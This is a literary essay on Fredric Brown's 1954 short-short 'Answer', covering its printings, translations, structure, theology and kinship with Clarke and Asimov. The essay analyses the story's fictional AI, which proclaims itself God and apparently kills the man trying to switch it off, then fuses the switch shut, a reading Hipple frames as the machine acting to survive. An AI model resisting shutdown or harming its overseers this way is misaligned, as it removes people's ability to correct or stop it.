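# Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954): text, publication history and how the story works

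## The story, its author and its printings

"Answer" is a science fiction story by the American writer Fredric Brown (1906–1972). It is about one page long and describes the switching-on of a computer that connects all the other computers in the universe. The New York publisher E. P. Dutton first published it in September 1954, in Brown's collection *Angels and Spaceships*, and editors have reprinted it ever since.

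In Brown's *Answer*, a man named Dwar Ev solders the last connection with gold while a dozen television cameras watch him. He then stands beside a switch that will connect the computers of all ninety-six billion inhabited planets into one machine, which Brown calls a "supercalculator" and a "cybernetics machine". (Norbert Wiener had named cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in machines and animals, but Brown uses the word for advanced computing.) A second man, Dwar Reyn, speaks briefly to an audience of trillions and gives the signal. Dwar Ev throws the switch, power hums, lights flash along a panel miles long, and he offers Dwar Reyn the honour of the first question. Dwar Reyn asks one that no single machine has been able to answer, "Is there a God?" The joined machine replies at once, "Yes, now there is a God." Suddenly afraid, Dwar Ev jumps for the switch,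 but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses it shut.

The man who dies is the one who made the connection. Brown doesn't say what happens to Dwar Reyn, who asked the question.

According to Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* (2013), Brown worked as a proofreader for the *Milwaukee Journal* and wrote for the pulp magazines on the side. SF Encyclopedia's *Brown, Fredric* suggests that he is best known for his detective novels, above all *The Fabulous Clipjoint* (1947), which won an Edgar Award. His science fiction includes the novels *What Mad Universe* (1949) and *Martians, Go Home* (1955), and the story "Arena" (1944), which became a *Star Trek* episode in 1967. His speciality, though, was the vignette, or short-short, a complete story of a few hundred words. Of the 47 pieces in his collection *Nightmares and Geezenstacks* (1961), 38 are vignettes. SF Encyclopedia says they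 have "sudden joke climaxes whose ironies are often cruel", a description that fits "Answer", though the entry does not mention it.

Readers often compare Brown to O. Henry, the American master of the twist ending, which changes how the reader understands the rest of the story. Black Gate calls the comparison apt. In a preface to Brown's story, the novelist David Drake puts the length of a vignette at 300 to 500 words and says he can think of nobody who wrote good ones more often or more consistently. He adds that "Answer" looks easy to duplicate, but that he failed every time he tried.

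### *Angels and Spaceships*

The Dutton hardcover had 224 pages and cost $2.75, according to Author Wars' online bibliography page *Angels and Spaceships*. It contains an introduction by Brown and seventeen stories. Eight had already run in magazines between 1941 and 1949, four in *Astounding* and four in *Unknown*. The other nine were new and very short. New and old stories alternate, beginning and ending with a new one. "Answer" is third, between "Placet Is a Crazy Place" and "Etaoin Shrdlu".

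No earlier magazine appearance of "Answer" is on record. The story index of Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, lists the Dutton book as its first printing, while most nearby entries give a magazine and a month. Telltale Books' *Answer* also lists the book and gives the month, September. Magazines did publish some of Brown's vignettes. *Galaxy* ran two, "Experiment" and "Sentry", in February 1954, and *Beyond Fantasy Fiction* ran another, "Naturally", in the same month the collection came out. It is unclear why nine more went straight into the book. Perhaps Brown or Dutton wanted something new to set beside stories that were by then five to thirteen years old.

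The reviewers liked the book. In the December 1954 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, Anthony Boucher found in it "a little of everything, from screwball fantasy to sober science fiction" and praised its "delightfully crisp writing". P. Schuyler Miller, in the February 1955 *Astounding*, called the stories "good fun" but thought Brown's novels more impressive. Groff Conklin, in the March 1955 *Galaxy*, called the collection "perfectly delightful" and counted eight of Brown's "very best stories" in it. The book contains eight magazine stories, so Conklin may have meant those and considered the vignettes extras, but the matching number could be a coincidence.

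Damon Knight also reviewed the collection in the May 1955 *Science Fiction Quarterly*, according to Author Wars. The English novelist and anthologist Edmund Crispin called it "intelligent science fiction at its fascinating best," a line quoted in Fantastic Fiction's *Star Shine*. Both men later included "Answer" in their own anthologies.

### What the anthologists took it for

Gollancz published the collection in London in 1955, again at 224 pages, and Bantam published a paperback in 1956, retitled *Star Shine*. UNC Libraries' *Star Shine* records the cover line, "Seventeen startling science fiction stories". Later collections of Brown's work also include "Answer". Robert Bloch chose it for *The Best of Fredric Brown* (January 1977). Ben Yalow included it in *From These Ashes*, the complete short science fiction, which came out in February 2001; NESFA Press' *From These Ashes* lists a second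 edition from November 2025. Wildside Press included it in an inexpensive ebook, *The Fredric Brown Megapack*, in 2013.

Collections of Brown's own work can include the story simply because he wrote it, but an anthologist needs another reason. Many anthologists have chosen it. *Analysis of "The Last Question" by Isaac Asimov and "Answer"* (2014), a blog post on two stories that readers often pair, counts at least seventeen reprints, and Author Wars' *Answer* lists twenty dated printings between 1954 and 1992, including reissues.

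Crispin was the first to anthologize the story, in *Best SF Three* (Faber and Faber, 1958), whose title doesn't indicate a theme. He used it again in *The Stars and Under* in 1968. Knight printed it the same year in *The Metal Smile*, and from then on "Answer" was seen mainly as a computer story. Schlock Value's *"Answer" by Fredric Brown* (2017) quotes the blurb of Knight's book, which dates "our cybernetic society" from the punched-card warning not to fold, bend or mutilate. The blurb also suggests that the thinking machine may have a greater "survival capacity" than its maker, which is an excellent summary of Brown's last two sentences.

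Two more computer anthologies reprinted the story in 1977. Abbe Mowshowitz's *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction* came from Addison-Wesley, a publisher of technical textbooks, and Dennie L. Van Tassel's *Computers, Computers, Computers: In Fiction and in Verse* came from Thomas Nelson in August. Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg, who edited many anthologies, then included it in three books with Charles G. Waugh: *Thinking Machines* (1981), which has 48 pages; *Science Fiction A to Z* (1982), arranged as a dictionary of themes; and *Those Amazing Electronic Thinking Machines!* (1983). It also appeared in *Machines That Think*, a collection of more than 600 pages billed in its subtitle as the best stories about robots and computers.

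Readers looking up the story in indexes can confuse it with Hal Clement's "Answer", a different computer story published in *Astounding* in April 1947. Author Wars shows that Conklin reprinted Clement's story in 1954 in *Science Fiction Thinking Machines*, a title very close to that of the Asimov, Greenberg and Waugh book containing Brown's story.

Asimov and Greenberg also edited anthologies that were not about machines. With Joseph D. Olander, they included the story in *Microcosmic Tales* (1980), a collection of very short stories. In the table of contents that PaperBackSwap reproduces, "Answer" begins on page 112 and the next story on page 113. Asimov and Greenberg's *Great SF Stories 16* (May 1987) collected stories from 1954.

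Other editors chose the story for different reasons. Brian W. Aldiss included it in *Space Opera* (1974), presumably for the scale of its ninety-six billion planets, though it was an odd choice because it has no spaceship, battle or hero. It is also in *The Monster Book of Monsters*, presumably because of what the machine does at the end, since Brown's phrase "monster computing machines" means only that the machines are huge. It fits even less well in *War with the Robots*, because the joined machine has a panel and a voice but no body, and the war is over in three sentences. T. E. D. Klein ran "Answer" in the September/October 1984 issue of *Rod Serling's The Twilight Zone Magazine*, a natural place for a twist ending. That is the first magazine printing listed in the bibliographies, thirty years after the book.

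The story also appears in schoolbooks. Herbert Kaußen and Rudi Renné included it in a 79-page English-language reader for Langenscheidt-Longman in Munich (1990), and it is in *Science Fiction Stories*, a slim Oxford University Press anthology. The story suits a lesson well because it is a page of plain prose with a surprise at the end.

The more recent anthologies tend to be retrospective. Baen Books printed "Answer" in *The World Turned Upside Down*, which includes Drake's preface, and again in *If This Goes Wrong...*. Aldiss reprinted it in *A Science Fiction Omnibus*, which Penguin published in 2007, thirty-three years after his *Space Opera*.

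None of the anthology titles listed at Author Wars indicates a book about God, faith or myth, even though the only question anybody asks the machine is whether there is a God. The editors classified the story by what the characters build rather than what they ask.

### Translations and variant wordings

Most translators used their language's word for "answer" as the title: *Het antwoord* in Dutch (1957), *La risposta* in Italian (1961), *La réponse* in French (1974), *Die Antwort* in German (1981), *Odpowiedź* in Polish (1983) and *A válasz* in Hungarian (1990). In 1984, however, a German publisher issued the story as *Du sollst dir kein Bild machen*, "You shall not make yourself an image", after the biblical commandment against idols. This title presents the builders as people who have broken a law by making a god, and it does so before the story begins, whereas Brown's title reveals nothing.

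Translators have made more consequential changes to the text than to the title. Carlo Fruttero's Italian version, which appears in Brown (1982), renders the reply as "Sì: adesso, Dio c'è", roughly "Yes: now, God exists". Brown's machine says "a God", as if God were one of a class, but Fruttero omits the article, so the word reads like a name. He also made the ending harsher by adding that the lightning burns Dwar Ev to ash and that the lever is nailed in place "per sempre" (for ever), where Brown has no ash and no "for ever".

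The Spanish text of Brown's *La respuesta* has a more serious error. In English, the switch connects the planets' computers "into one supercalculator", so the joined machine does not exist until Dwar Ev acts. In Spanish, the switch connects them "con una supercalculadora", *with* a supercalculator, as if that machine already existed. This weakens the reply, which depends on the machine having just come into being. The Spanish also reduces the audience from trillions to "miles de millones", thousands of millions, which could leave most of the ninety-six billion planets without a single viewer.

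English copies also differ, though in smaller ways. The best-known difference is in the second sentence, which describes the sub-ether, an invented medium that carries the television pictures. In the Baen text, the "sub-ether bore through the universe a dozen pictures" of Dwar Ev at work. A copy of Brown's *Answer* (2022) on John Spence's website has "subether bore throughout the universe", and Bustle quotes the same wording but misspells the hero's name as "Dwan Ev". "Throughout" is a little clearer, because a reader may briefly take "bore through" to mean drilling.

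Another web copy, Brown's *Answer* (1954) as the writer Calum Chace posted it, agrees with Baen on "sub-ether bore through" but goes its own way elsewhere. Dwar Reyn promises a question "that" no single machine has been able to answer, where the other texts have "which". The planets' computers become "the one super-calculator" instead of "one supercalculator". The machine answers "without the clicking of single relay", which must be a typing slip for "a single relay". (A relay is an electrically operated switch, common in early computers, that clicks as it works.)

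It is hard to say where these differences came from, because Spence's copy and Chace's both lack a source citation. Spence's has the British spelling "honour", which might come from the Gollancz or Crispin printing, or just from a British typist. Checking the Dutton first edition would show which form of the sub-ether sentence Brown's readers saw in 1954. All the differences are in the narration and in the polite words that Dwar Ev and Dwar Reyn exchange before the question. From "Is there a God?" onwards, the three full texts agree word for word, apart from Chace's missing "a".

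## How the story is told in about 250 words

"Answer" has 252 words in eleven paragraphs, counting a hyphenated word such as "ninety-six" as one. That total is the same in the Baen text and in the printed text on page 255 of NESFA Press's *From These Ashes*, which Hipple (2020) quotes in full in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*. The reviewer at Schlock Value counted only about 150 words, and Kirkus Reviews (2001) put the story among Brown's "200-word wonders".

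Brown divides the words very unevenly:

| What happens | Words | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Dwar Ev solders the connection and moves to the switch, which Brown describes | 106 | 106 |
| Dwar Reyn addresses the audience and gives the order | 20 | 126 |
| Dwar Ev throws the switch and the machine starts up | 26 | 152 |
| The two men exchange courtesies | 40 | 192 |
| Dwar Reyn turns and asks his question | 10 | 202 |
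| Brown describes the voice | 13 | 215 |
| The machine replies | 6 | 221 |
| Dwar Ev takes fright and jumps | 15 | 236 |
| Lightning strikes | 16 | 252 |

The order to connect the machines ends at word 126, exactly halfway through, and the question ends about four fifths of the way through. Until then, the ceremony goes according to plan. Both reversals, the reply and the lightning, come in the last fifty words. Only fifteen words separate them, so the reader has no more time to take in the reply than Dwar Ev has to understand it and act.

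Brown slows down once in this last stretch, between the question and the reply. Oddly, he makes the reader wait there with thirteen words about how quickly the machine answered, "without hesitation, without the clicking of a single relay."

The sentences get shorter as well. The three longest, of 24, 24 and 49 words, are all in the first two paragraphs. No later sentence is longer than 16 words, and only the last reaches 16, in which lightning kills the man and fuses the switch shut.

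The 49-word sentence describing the switch takes up nearly a fifth of the story. It uses "all" six times, including for the machines, planets, knowledge and galaxies, and then "one" twice, in "one supercalculator, one cybernetics machine", so the wording gathers everything into a single thing, as the switch will. Strictly speaking, it is a fragment. It begins "The switch that would connect" and never reaches a main verb, so it describes the switch's enormous powers without having the switch do anything. Brown probably did this on purpose, since Robert Bloch, who knew him in Milwaukee, calls him "a grammatical purist" in his introduction to *The Best of Fredric Brown* (1976).

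### What Brown leaves out

Brown doesn't describe either man, name the planet they are on or explain why anybody wanted the machine. He names no emotion until Dwar Ev's fear after the reply, and gives no sign that the men are outdoors until the "cloudless sky" in the last sentence. He stops before anyone can react to Dwar Ev's death. He gives the machine no more character than the men. Hipple praises the "exquisite economy" that lets Brown avoid specifying the machine's metaphysical views.

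Ritual fills most of the gaps. Dwar Ev solders "ceremoniously", and with gold. He nods to Dwar Reyn, who makes a speech and lets a moment's silence pass. Dwar Ev offers him "the honor" of the first question, and he replies in the language of proclamations, "It shall be". Readers know how opening ceremonies go, so Brown doesn't have to supply motives. Dwar Ev throws the switch because the ceremony has reached that point. An engineer trying out a new computer would presumably start with a sum he could check, but Dwar Reyn is a dignitary going first in front of trillions, so he asks the biggest question he can think of.

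The invented names quickly suggest a distant time or people. Brown never explains "Dwar", which could be a title, a family name or the mark of some order. He always uses the full names, "Dwar Ev" five times and "Dwar Reyn" four. They take up 18 of the 252 words, which is a lot in so short a story, but full names suit a ceremony, and they help separate Dwar Ev, who works with his hands, from Dwar Reyn, who talks, when a reader could easily mix them up.

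"Ninety-six billion" planets sounds like an actual count, as a round hundred billion would not. The story's numbers convey scale, but dividing them gives odd results. If ten trillion people are watching, that is about a hundred per planet. Even 999 trillion, the most that "trillions" can reasonably mean, would be about ten thousand per planet, the population of a small town. Either very few people on each planet are watching, or Brown never did the division. Few readers will do it in the minute the story takes, so the mismatch hardly matters.

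### The words that come back

Brown repeats several words that he could easily have varied, in addition to "switch", which any story about a switch will repeat. He had worked as a proofreader and would have noticed the repetition.

"Now" is the most important of them. It is the first word Brown quotes, since he only summarises Dwar Reyn's speech, and Dwar Reyn uses it to tell Dwar Ev to make the connection. The machine uses it 93 words later, in its reply, to date the result. "Now, Dwar Ev" sounds ordinary on a first reading but ominous on a second, because Dwar Reyn is setting the moment from which the machine will say there is a God.

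"Mighty" describes first the hum of power from all those planets and then the voice. Brown writes "The mighty voice" as if he had already mentioned one, though nothing has shown that the machine can talk. Repeating the adjective makes the voice seem familiar, because the reader has already heard one mighty sound from the panel.

Brown uses "flashed" twice, first for the lights on the panel and then for the fear on Dwar Ev's face. He doesn't use it for the lightning, where it would be a natural word. "Single" first describes a whole machine, when we learn that no single machine on any planet has been able to answer the question, and then a small part, when the joined machine answers it without the click of a single relay. "Face" also appears twice, as a verb when Dwar Reyn turns towards the machine and as a noun for Dwar Ev's face, though that repetition may be an accident.

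The switch appears five times. Dwar Ev stands beside it, Brown describes it, Dwar Ev throws it, he leaps for it, and the lightning fuses it. Brown made his name with detective novels, and he plants the switch as a detective writer might, in full view but described so grandly that nobody thinks of it as an off switch. He presents it only as a way to connect things until Dwar Ev jumps to turn it off.

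### Changing the ending

Even the machine's reply mostly repeats Dwar Reyn's question. Four of its six words are his, with "is" and "there" reversed, and the machine adds only "Yes" and "now".

Without the word "now", the machine would only be confirming that God had existed before the ceremony. Dwar Reyn would have his answer, the believers among the trillions would be delighted, and Dwar Ev would have no reason to be afraid. The lightning would look like the work of the God whose existence the machine had just reported.

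This has happened by accident. The PDF of Hipple's article prints the reply correctly, but a web text of the same article has "Yes, there is a God." Probably "now" was in italics and the conversion lost it. The web text is also missing the italicized side of a quoted conversation with ELIZA, a 1960s computer program. Anyone who reads the story there will find Hipple's commentary puzzling, because he goes on to write that Dwar Reyn knows where he stands "for the very first time".

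Readers who know the story remember the word "now". In a comment under Black Gate's *Wit and Play in Classic Science Fiction*, Thomas Parker makes a typing error when quoting the reply, but he puts "NOW" in capitals.

The story could also be cut straight after the reply, at 221 words. It would then end on its best line, where a person telling it as a joke might well stop. But nothing would show that the machine wasn't boasting, or even being witty. The blog post *Analysis of "The Last Question" by Isaac Asimov and "Answer"* describes Brown's focus as "the humor/horror of it all", and most of the horror is in the 31 words this cut removes. Brown also gives the switch 49 words, and without the last two paragraphs its only use would be to turn the machine on.

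If Dwar Ev reached the switch and it worked, there would have been a God for a few seconds, and the story would be about a hero's narrow escape. If he pulled it and nothing happened, the machine would be out of control but wouldn't have visibly done anything, and a loose wire might be to blame. Brown instead has a single bolt strike him down on the way and fuse the switch "shut", so that it can't be used to turn the machine off. The word could mislead a reader who isn't used to electrical terms. A shut switch is a closed circuit, so the current is still flowing and the planets are still connected.

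### Is it a gimmick?

Kirkus Reviews calls Brown's collected stories "gimmicky" but "still worth reading". The complaint is presumably that such a story has only its trick ending, which works once. Even Bloch, an admirer, writes in his introduction that "not all of that work was dependent upon gimmickry", which implies that some of it was. SF Encyclopedia, however, considers Brown "possibly at his best" in his short fiction.

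The charge is partly fair for "Answer". Without its last fifty words, the story would be a dull account of an opening ceremony, and it gives the reader no character to care about. The Kirkus review isn't the most reliable source, though. It calls the story "The Answer" and says that "a machine and its inventor pay the ultimate price" for demanding to know whether God exists. But the machine survives, and the man who dies isn't the one who asked. The review turns the story into a neater fable about pride than the one Brown wrote.

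Many of the twist endings in *The Best of Fredric Brown* seemed unsatisfying to Black Gate's reviewer at first, but the annoyance had mostly gone on rereading. This may mean the stories have more to offer than their twists, since a story with nothing else should disappoint on rereading. It is weak evidence about "Answer", which the review lists but doesn't discuss, and the reviewer suspects that mood had a lot to do with the change.

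Jim Baen writes in his afterword to Brown's story that he had read Asimov's "The Last Question" some years earlier, and that his first thought on reading "Answer" was "It's the same story!" He then decided that only the plot was the same. The ending can't have surprised him much, but he valued the story anyway. He writes that it made him care less about originality and more about "story values", and that he built three lines of science fiction books on that principle.

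Brown had written much longer and much worse jokes. James Enge, in Black Gate's *The Good, the Brown, and the Kornbluth* (2009), complains that "Pi in the Sky" (1945) is a one-punch joke inflated to the length of a novelette, with two characters who do nothing to advance the plot. He blames magazines that paid by the word, and he prefers the "shrewd, deadly" short-shorts that Brown wrote later. "Pi in the Sky" comes immediately before "Answer" in *The Best of Fredric Brown*. Bloch remembers the pulps paying one or two cents a word in the 1940s. At those rates, "Answer" would have earned either $2.52, which is less than the price of the book it appeared in, or $5.04.

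Enge objects to padding, which is a better objection than gimmickry, because a joke can be worth a page but not thirty. This objection also helps explain the failed imitations that David Drake admits to in his preface. By his measure, "Answer" is about fifty words too short to be a vignette. An imitator can borrow the twist in a sentence, but the two hundred words before it are presumably harder to write, because they have to read as mere ceremony while placing the switch and the word "now" where the ending will need them.

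## What the reply claims and what the lightning adds

Most readers get the joke at once, and Schlock Value finds "no ambiguity" in it. It is harder to say what the machine is claiming. It never says "I am God", or "I" at all. Dwar Reyn and the reader have to work out who the God is, and they presumably do it by filling in something like this:

1. Until Dwar Ev threw the switch, there was no God.
2. The joined machine has all the knowledge of all the galaxies.
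3. Anything with that much knowledge is a God.
4. So there is a God now.

Brown's narrator says almost explicitly what the machine knows when he describes the switch. The word "now" in the reply suggests, but doesn't state, that there was no God before. Someone on a platform who says "Now there's a train" hasn't strictly denied that there was one five minutes ago, but everybody will assume there wasn't. The whole claim depends on the idea that knowledge makes a God, which nobody in the story states.

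If the reasoning holds, the right answer to Dwar Reyn's question was no until he and Dwar Ev threw the switch to find out. Throwing the switch changed the answer to yes.

The reasoning also explains why no single machine had been able to answer. Each knew only part of the universe, and a God might always have been somewhere else. To rule that out, a machine would need to know about everywhere, which would make it a God itself. So "no" had been the correct answer for the whole history of the universe, but no machine could have known enough to give it. Brown may not have worked this out, but it makes Dwar Reyn's polite remark about single machines more apt than it looks.

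### Is the machine God?

The only evidence that there was no God before the ceremony is the machine's word. An atheist would accept it, and Curtis Evans's CrimeReads article *Frederic Brown Chronicler of Con Artists, Clowns and Capitalist Excess* reports that Brown described himself as one, but the twist depends on the machine's claim whatever Brown believed. A believer could answer that the machine has only pooled what the inhabitants of the universe have found out. If none of them had found God, the pooled records wouldn't include God either, which would be weak evidence that no God existed.

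The machine's knowledge in general has the same gap. Philosophers usually take omniscience to mean knowing every truth. "All the knowledge of all the galaxies" is only what somebody has discovered and put into a computer, which could be far less. The switch connects only the populated planets, so the number of pebbles on an empty planet may be missing from all ninety-six billion computers, and joining them would not supply it.

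Joining the machines could produce other things, though, such as a theorem that nobody knew, if one planet has half of the proof and another has the other half. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, an essay on religion and science fiction, counts Brown's machine among the genre's "omniscient digital deities" and argues similarly that, in worlds too vast for a human mind, something that can take in and synthesize all the data is "a kind of god". That fairly describes how such a machine would look to people, but Dwar Reyn was asking about much more than "a kind of god". Synthesis should also take some time, yet this machine answers without hesitation. Perhaps it is very fast, or perhaps it had nothing to work out and only needed to notice that it existed.

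Knowing everything is also different from being able to do anything. A prisoner may understand exactly how the lock works and still be unable to leave the cell. Brown mentions a surge of power from all the planets when the machine starts, but this is electrical power, which the machine uses for most of the story to hum, flash and talk. The lightning is the only sign of omnipotence, and it is a modest one because a single bolt hits just one man and one switch.

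Classical theism, the view of God that many Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers have held, rules the machine out sooner. On this view God has no beginning and no maker, and everything else depends on God, so nothing that begins to exist could be God, however much it knew. The joke depends on the word "now", which implies that there was no God before the machine and so rules the machine out on this view.

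The machine is closer to a god of Greek myth such as Zeus, who was born, had enemies and threw thunderbolts at them. Its reply doesn't make clear which sort of god it means. The words "a God" repeat Dwar Reyn's question, "Is there a God?", which is the usual way to ask in English, so they need not mean one god among several.

Nothing in the story shows that the machine is good. It first speaks to answer a civil question, and three sentences later it has killed a man. A benevolent machine might kill one person to go on helping trillions, but Brown gives no hint of that or any other motive.

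### What creator and creature owe each other

Even if the machine is a God of some kind, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to worship it. In *Creatures and creators* (2025), Brecka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, asks whether being a creator is what makes God worthy of worship. He never mentions Brown. His subject is artificial general intelligence, by which he means a future technology well beyond today's language models. He argues that if people built it, they would come as close as they ever could to God's position as creator.

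Brecka considers whether a creature might owe its creator worship, obedience and gratitude, and whether a creator might owe its creature love or deliverance from evil. He then uses the machine to test claims about God. Anyone who thinks an artificial mind would have no duty to worship the humans who made it has some evidence that any duty we have to worship God doesn't come from God making us. Anyone who thinks we do owe God worship for making us may have to accept that the machine would owe it to us. People can resist both conclusions by pointing to differences between God and humanity, and Brecka grants that some are large, such as our being "less than perfectly good".

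In "Answer" the God is a joined machine that people built, so it can't ask for worship on the ground that it made the people watching. It owes gratitude to Dwar Ev and to everyone who built a computer on any of those planets, unless makers deserve none, in which case it loses one of the traditional reasons for worshipping any God. It would have to rely on its knowledge, its power or its goodness. It has plenty of knowledge but has shown no goodness, and worship based on power alone is hard to tell from fear.

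Brecka asks whether humans would have to promote the well-being of a mind they had made. If so, Dwar Ev is open to blame for trying to shut the machine down moments after starting it, and the lightning begins to look like self-defence. This is a stretch, since Brown never suggests that the machine can suffer or that disconnecting it would destroy a person, though Dwar Ev does move first.

### True, a boast, or an older god

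The simplest reading is that the reply is true and the joined machine is God. Dwar Ev seems to believe it immediately, before the lightning strikes, and he presumably knows the machine as well as anyone. But he would be just as frightened of a very powerful computer that had started calling itself God. The reply would then be a boast that the machine backs up with the lightning, and nothing in the story contradicts this reading.

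David Hipple, writing in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, thinks the difference hardly matters to the people standing in front of the machine. He reads "Answer" as an early meditation on what the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the Singularity, the arrival of machines more capable than human beings. In Hipple's account, the machine realizes that human morals need not constrain it, and its first actions, whether cruel or merely expedient, help it survive. He expects the surviving witnesses to appease it, and human concerns to give way to serving it, "perhaps de facto worship". He notes that people have long attributed personality to lightning, volcanoes and floods.

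Hipple draws on the computer gods of *Star Trek* for a working definition of a god as "a will that cannot be straightforwardly disputed". He concludes that whether we created such a god ourselves makes no significant moral or practical difference. Brecka's whole inquiry depends on the possibility that it does make a difference.

Hipple explains the fear on Dwar Ev's face better than the theological objections do, because a mistake about metaphysics wouldn't make anyone jump for a switch. But his definition is too broad, since a dictator with enough soldiers would satisfy it. He also adds some things that aren't in the story. Brown gives the machine no thoughts about morals and stops before any witness can appease it. Hipple is more careful about goodness, and quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that the numinous, the awe people feel before something utterly unlike themselves, "is not the same as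 the morally good".

Hipple also leaves open whether the builders have "incarnated" a deity that already existed. The University of Chicago Divinity School essay describes the same uncertainty in papers that the engineer Anthony Levandowski filed in 2015 for Way of the Future, a religious organization that would promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". "Realization" could mean building a Godhead or discovering one that already existed.

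Brown's wording makes an older god the least likely of the three. If God had always existed and had just moved into the machine, a plain "yes" would have been the natural answer. "Now there is a God" would have to mean "now there is one here, where you can talk to it", which is possible, but few people would read it that way.

### Who sends the lightning?

Brown doesn't say who sends the bolt, but most readers will assume the machine does. The timing and the result both support that reading. Only killing Dwar Ev would have left the switch for Dwar Reyn or anybody else to try, but the bolt also fuses it shut, so nobody can turn the machine off.

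Divine punishment and chance are both poor explanations for the lightning. The German title, which refers to graven images, suggests that an older God struck Dwar Ev down for making an idol, but this God would be leaving the idol switched on and making it harder to switch off. Lightning can travel several miles from a storm and strike under a clear sky, but it would have to hit Dwar Ev just as he reached for the switch.

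The bolt from the sky suggests that the machine can act beyond its own wiring. If Dwar Ev had died touching the switch, which carries a surge from ninety-six billion planets, his death would have looked like an electrical accident. Lightning is also an old weapon of the gods. Hipple calls it the "classic expression of divine power" when he discusses "The Apple", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode in which a computer that villagers revere uses it against intruders. Brown's surprise ending makes literal the English idiom "a bolt from the blue", which means a complete surprise.

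The lightning makes the machine's claim more frightening but in one way less convincing. A God whom nobody could harm would have no reason to protect a switch. If the machine sent the bolt, it had something to fear from a man who could reach the switch. Punishing Dwar Ev for his lack of faith wouldn't have required fusing the switch shut. Fusing it removes this particular weakness, so the machine ends the story somewhat closer to being a God than when it made the claim. It still runs on power from the planets, and Brown doesn't say whether anyone on them could cut it off.

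### Science fiction or fantasy?

Unexplained lightning from a cloudless sky could easily belong in a fantasy story. Writers of Brown's time disagreed about where fantasy ended and science fiction began. Ellis (2016), who collects their definitions, quotes Isaac Asimov warning in 1951 that true science fiction is not to be confused with "tales of the supernatural" or with fantasy of any sort. Asimov defined it instead as the branch of literature concerned with the impact of scientific advance on human beings. "Answer" certainly fits that definition, since Dwar Ev is struck down after switching on the new machine. It is also a supernatural tale if an older God sent the lightning, but it is science fiction with a missing explanation if the machine sent it by some physical means, perhaps through computers that control the weather.

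Ellis also quotes a 1953 passage about Theodore Sturgeon, whose definition of science fiction was supposed to exclude the cowboy story set on Mars instead of in Arizona. "Answer" fares better by that test. In many fantasies a magician calls up a spirit and can't send it back, but the spirit already exists. Brown needs a god that people build out of knowledge, so he couldn't replace the computer with a magic lamp.

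In an essay on the Library of America website, Robert A. Heinlein reports that Damon Knight, one of the story's anthologists, saw no clear distinction between fantasy and science fiction. Heinlein mildly objects that a definition is useless unless it limits something. Knight seems to be right about this story. Whether "Answer" is fantasy or science fiction depends on a fact that Brown left out, and a sentence about weather control would only have spoiled the ending. The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke later proposed that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", and Hipple applies this to Brown's story.

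### Clarke's computer and Asimov's

Clarke had brought a computer and God together a year before "Answer", in *The Nine Billion Names of God* (1953). Tibetan monks believe that the human race exists to list all the names of God, which they reckon number about nine billion. They have been writing out the names for three centuries and expect the task to take about fifteen thousand years in all. With a hired computer they finish in a little over three months. The two engineers who look after it think the project is crazy, and they slip away just before the end in case the monks blame them when nothing happens. Riding to the airfield under a clear night sky, they look up and see that the stars are going out.

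Clarke's computer prints lists and is never asked a question. It runs on a diesel generator that the monks installed to turn their prayer wheels, and it remains an ordinary machine throughout. In Clarke's story God existed all along and the sceptics were wrong, whereas Brown's sceptics were right until the ceremony, if the machine's answer is true. Both writers emphasise that the sky is clear, then use the sky to confirm a religious claim. Clarke's ending is quieter, even though it destroys the universe and Brown's kills only one man.

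Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" is no more scientific than Brown's story. Starlight takes years to reach the Earth, so God would have had to put the stars out long before, at different times, for the engineers to see them vanish together. The Science Fiction Writers of America still chose Clarke's story in 1970 as one of the best in their field.

Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) came closer to Brown's plot. In 2061, two drunk technicians make a five-dollar bet and ask a giant computer, Multivac, whether anyone could ever reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe. It replies that it has "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". Over the next ten trillion years, people ask five of its successors and get much the same reply. Finally the stars are dead and the last human mind has merged with the last computer, AC, which has collected all the data there are but has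 not yet put them together in every possible way. When it has done so, it knows how to reverse entropy, but nobody is left to tell. It therefore demonstrates the answer by saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

Asimov's computer avoids several of the objections to Brown's. It distinguishes having all the data from having the answer, and spends "a timeless interval" getting from one to the other. Its knowledge gives it much more power than a bolt of lightning. It also becomes a creator, which gives it a better claim to be God than Brown's machine has, although it never makes that claim. A strict classical theist would still reject it as God, because it descends from Multivac, which people built. That objection fails only if the universe it starts is the one in which people build Multivac. The echo of Genesis allows this reading, but Asimov doesn't state it.

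Asimov's characters have nothing to fear from the machine. They merge with it one by one, and he calls the change "somehow not a loss but a gain", whereas Dwar Ev tries to disconnect his machine within seconds. This difference largely supports Jim Baen's conclusion, in his afterword to Brown's story, that the two have the same plot but are different stories. In both, a computer greater than any before it answers a question that earlier ones could not, and ends up in the place of God. But Asimov's characters are asking for help, which eventually comes, while Dwar Reyn only wants information.

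Schlock Value prefers Brown's version and calls it "done and done", while Asimov's leaves the reviewer wondering what happens next. But Brown's ending could as easily be called the more open one. Anyone who knows Genesis has a fair idea of what follows the light in Asimov's story, whereas Brown stops with trillions of people watching a machine that has apparently just killed a man.

The stories also share some details. Multivac has "miles and miles of face", much like the miles-long panel in Brown's story. Its clicking relays fall silent before it first replies, and Brown's machine also answers without a click. Asimov may have remembered "Answer", or this may be how writers in the 1950s pictured a giant computer. He knew the story later, since he reprinted it in several anthologies.

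## The story and the computer joke that shares its ending

Many people know the end of "Answer" without having read it, because a popular joke has the same ending. Engineers build the most powerful computer in the world and ask it whether there is a God. Lights flash, and the computer replies, "There is now." Unlike in the story, nobody jumps for a switch or dies.

People usually tell the joke without naming an author. One reviewer called it "an ancient joke from the days of computer punch cards". In the reviewer's version, technicians fill a machine with every sort of knowledge, type in the question as a first test, and get "THERE IS NOW" on a strip of paper tape. The Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick objected in a mailing list post, *Yes, now there is a god!* (2002), that this was a famous story Fredric Brown published in 1954.

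He was right about the story, but the joke could still be older. In that case Brown was retelling the joke, and the people who tell it today did not get it from him.

### Which came first?

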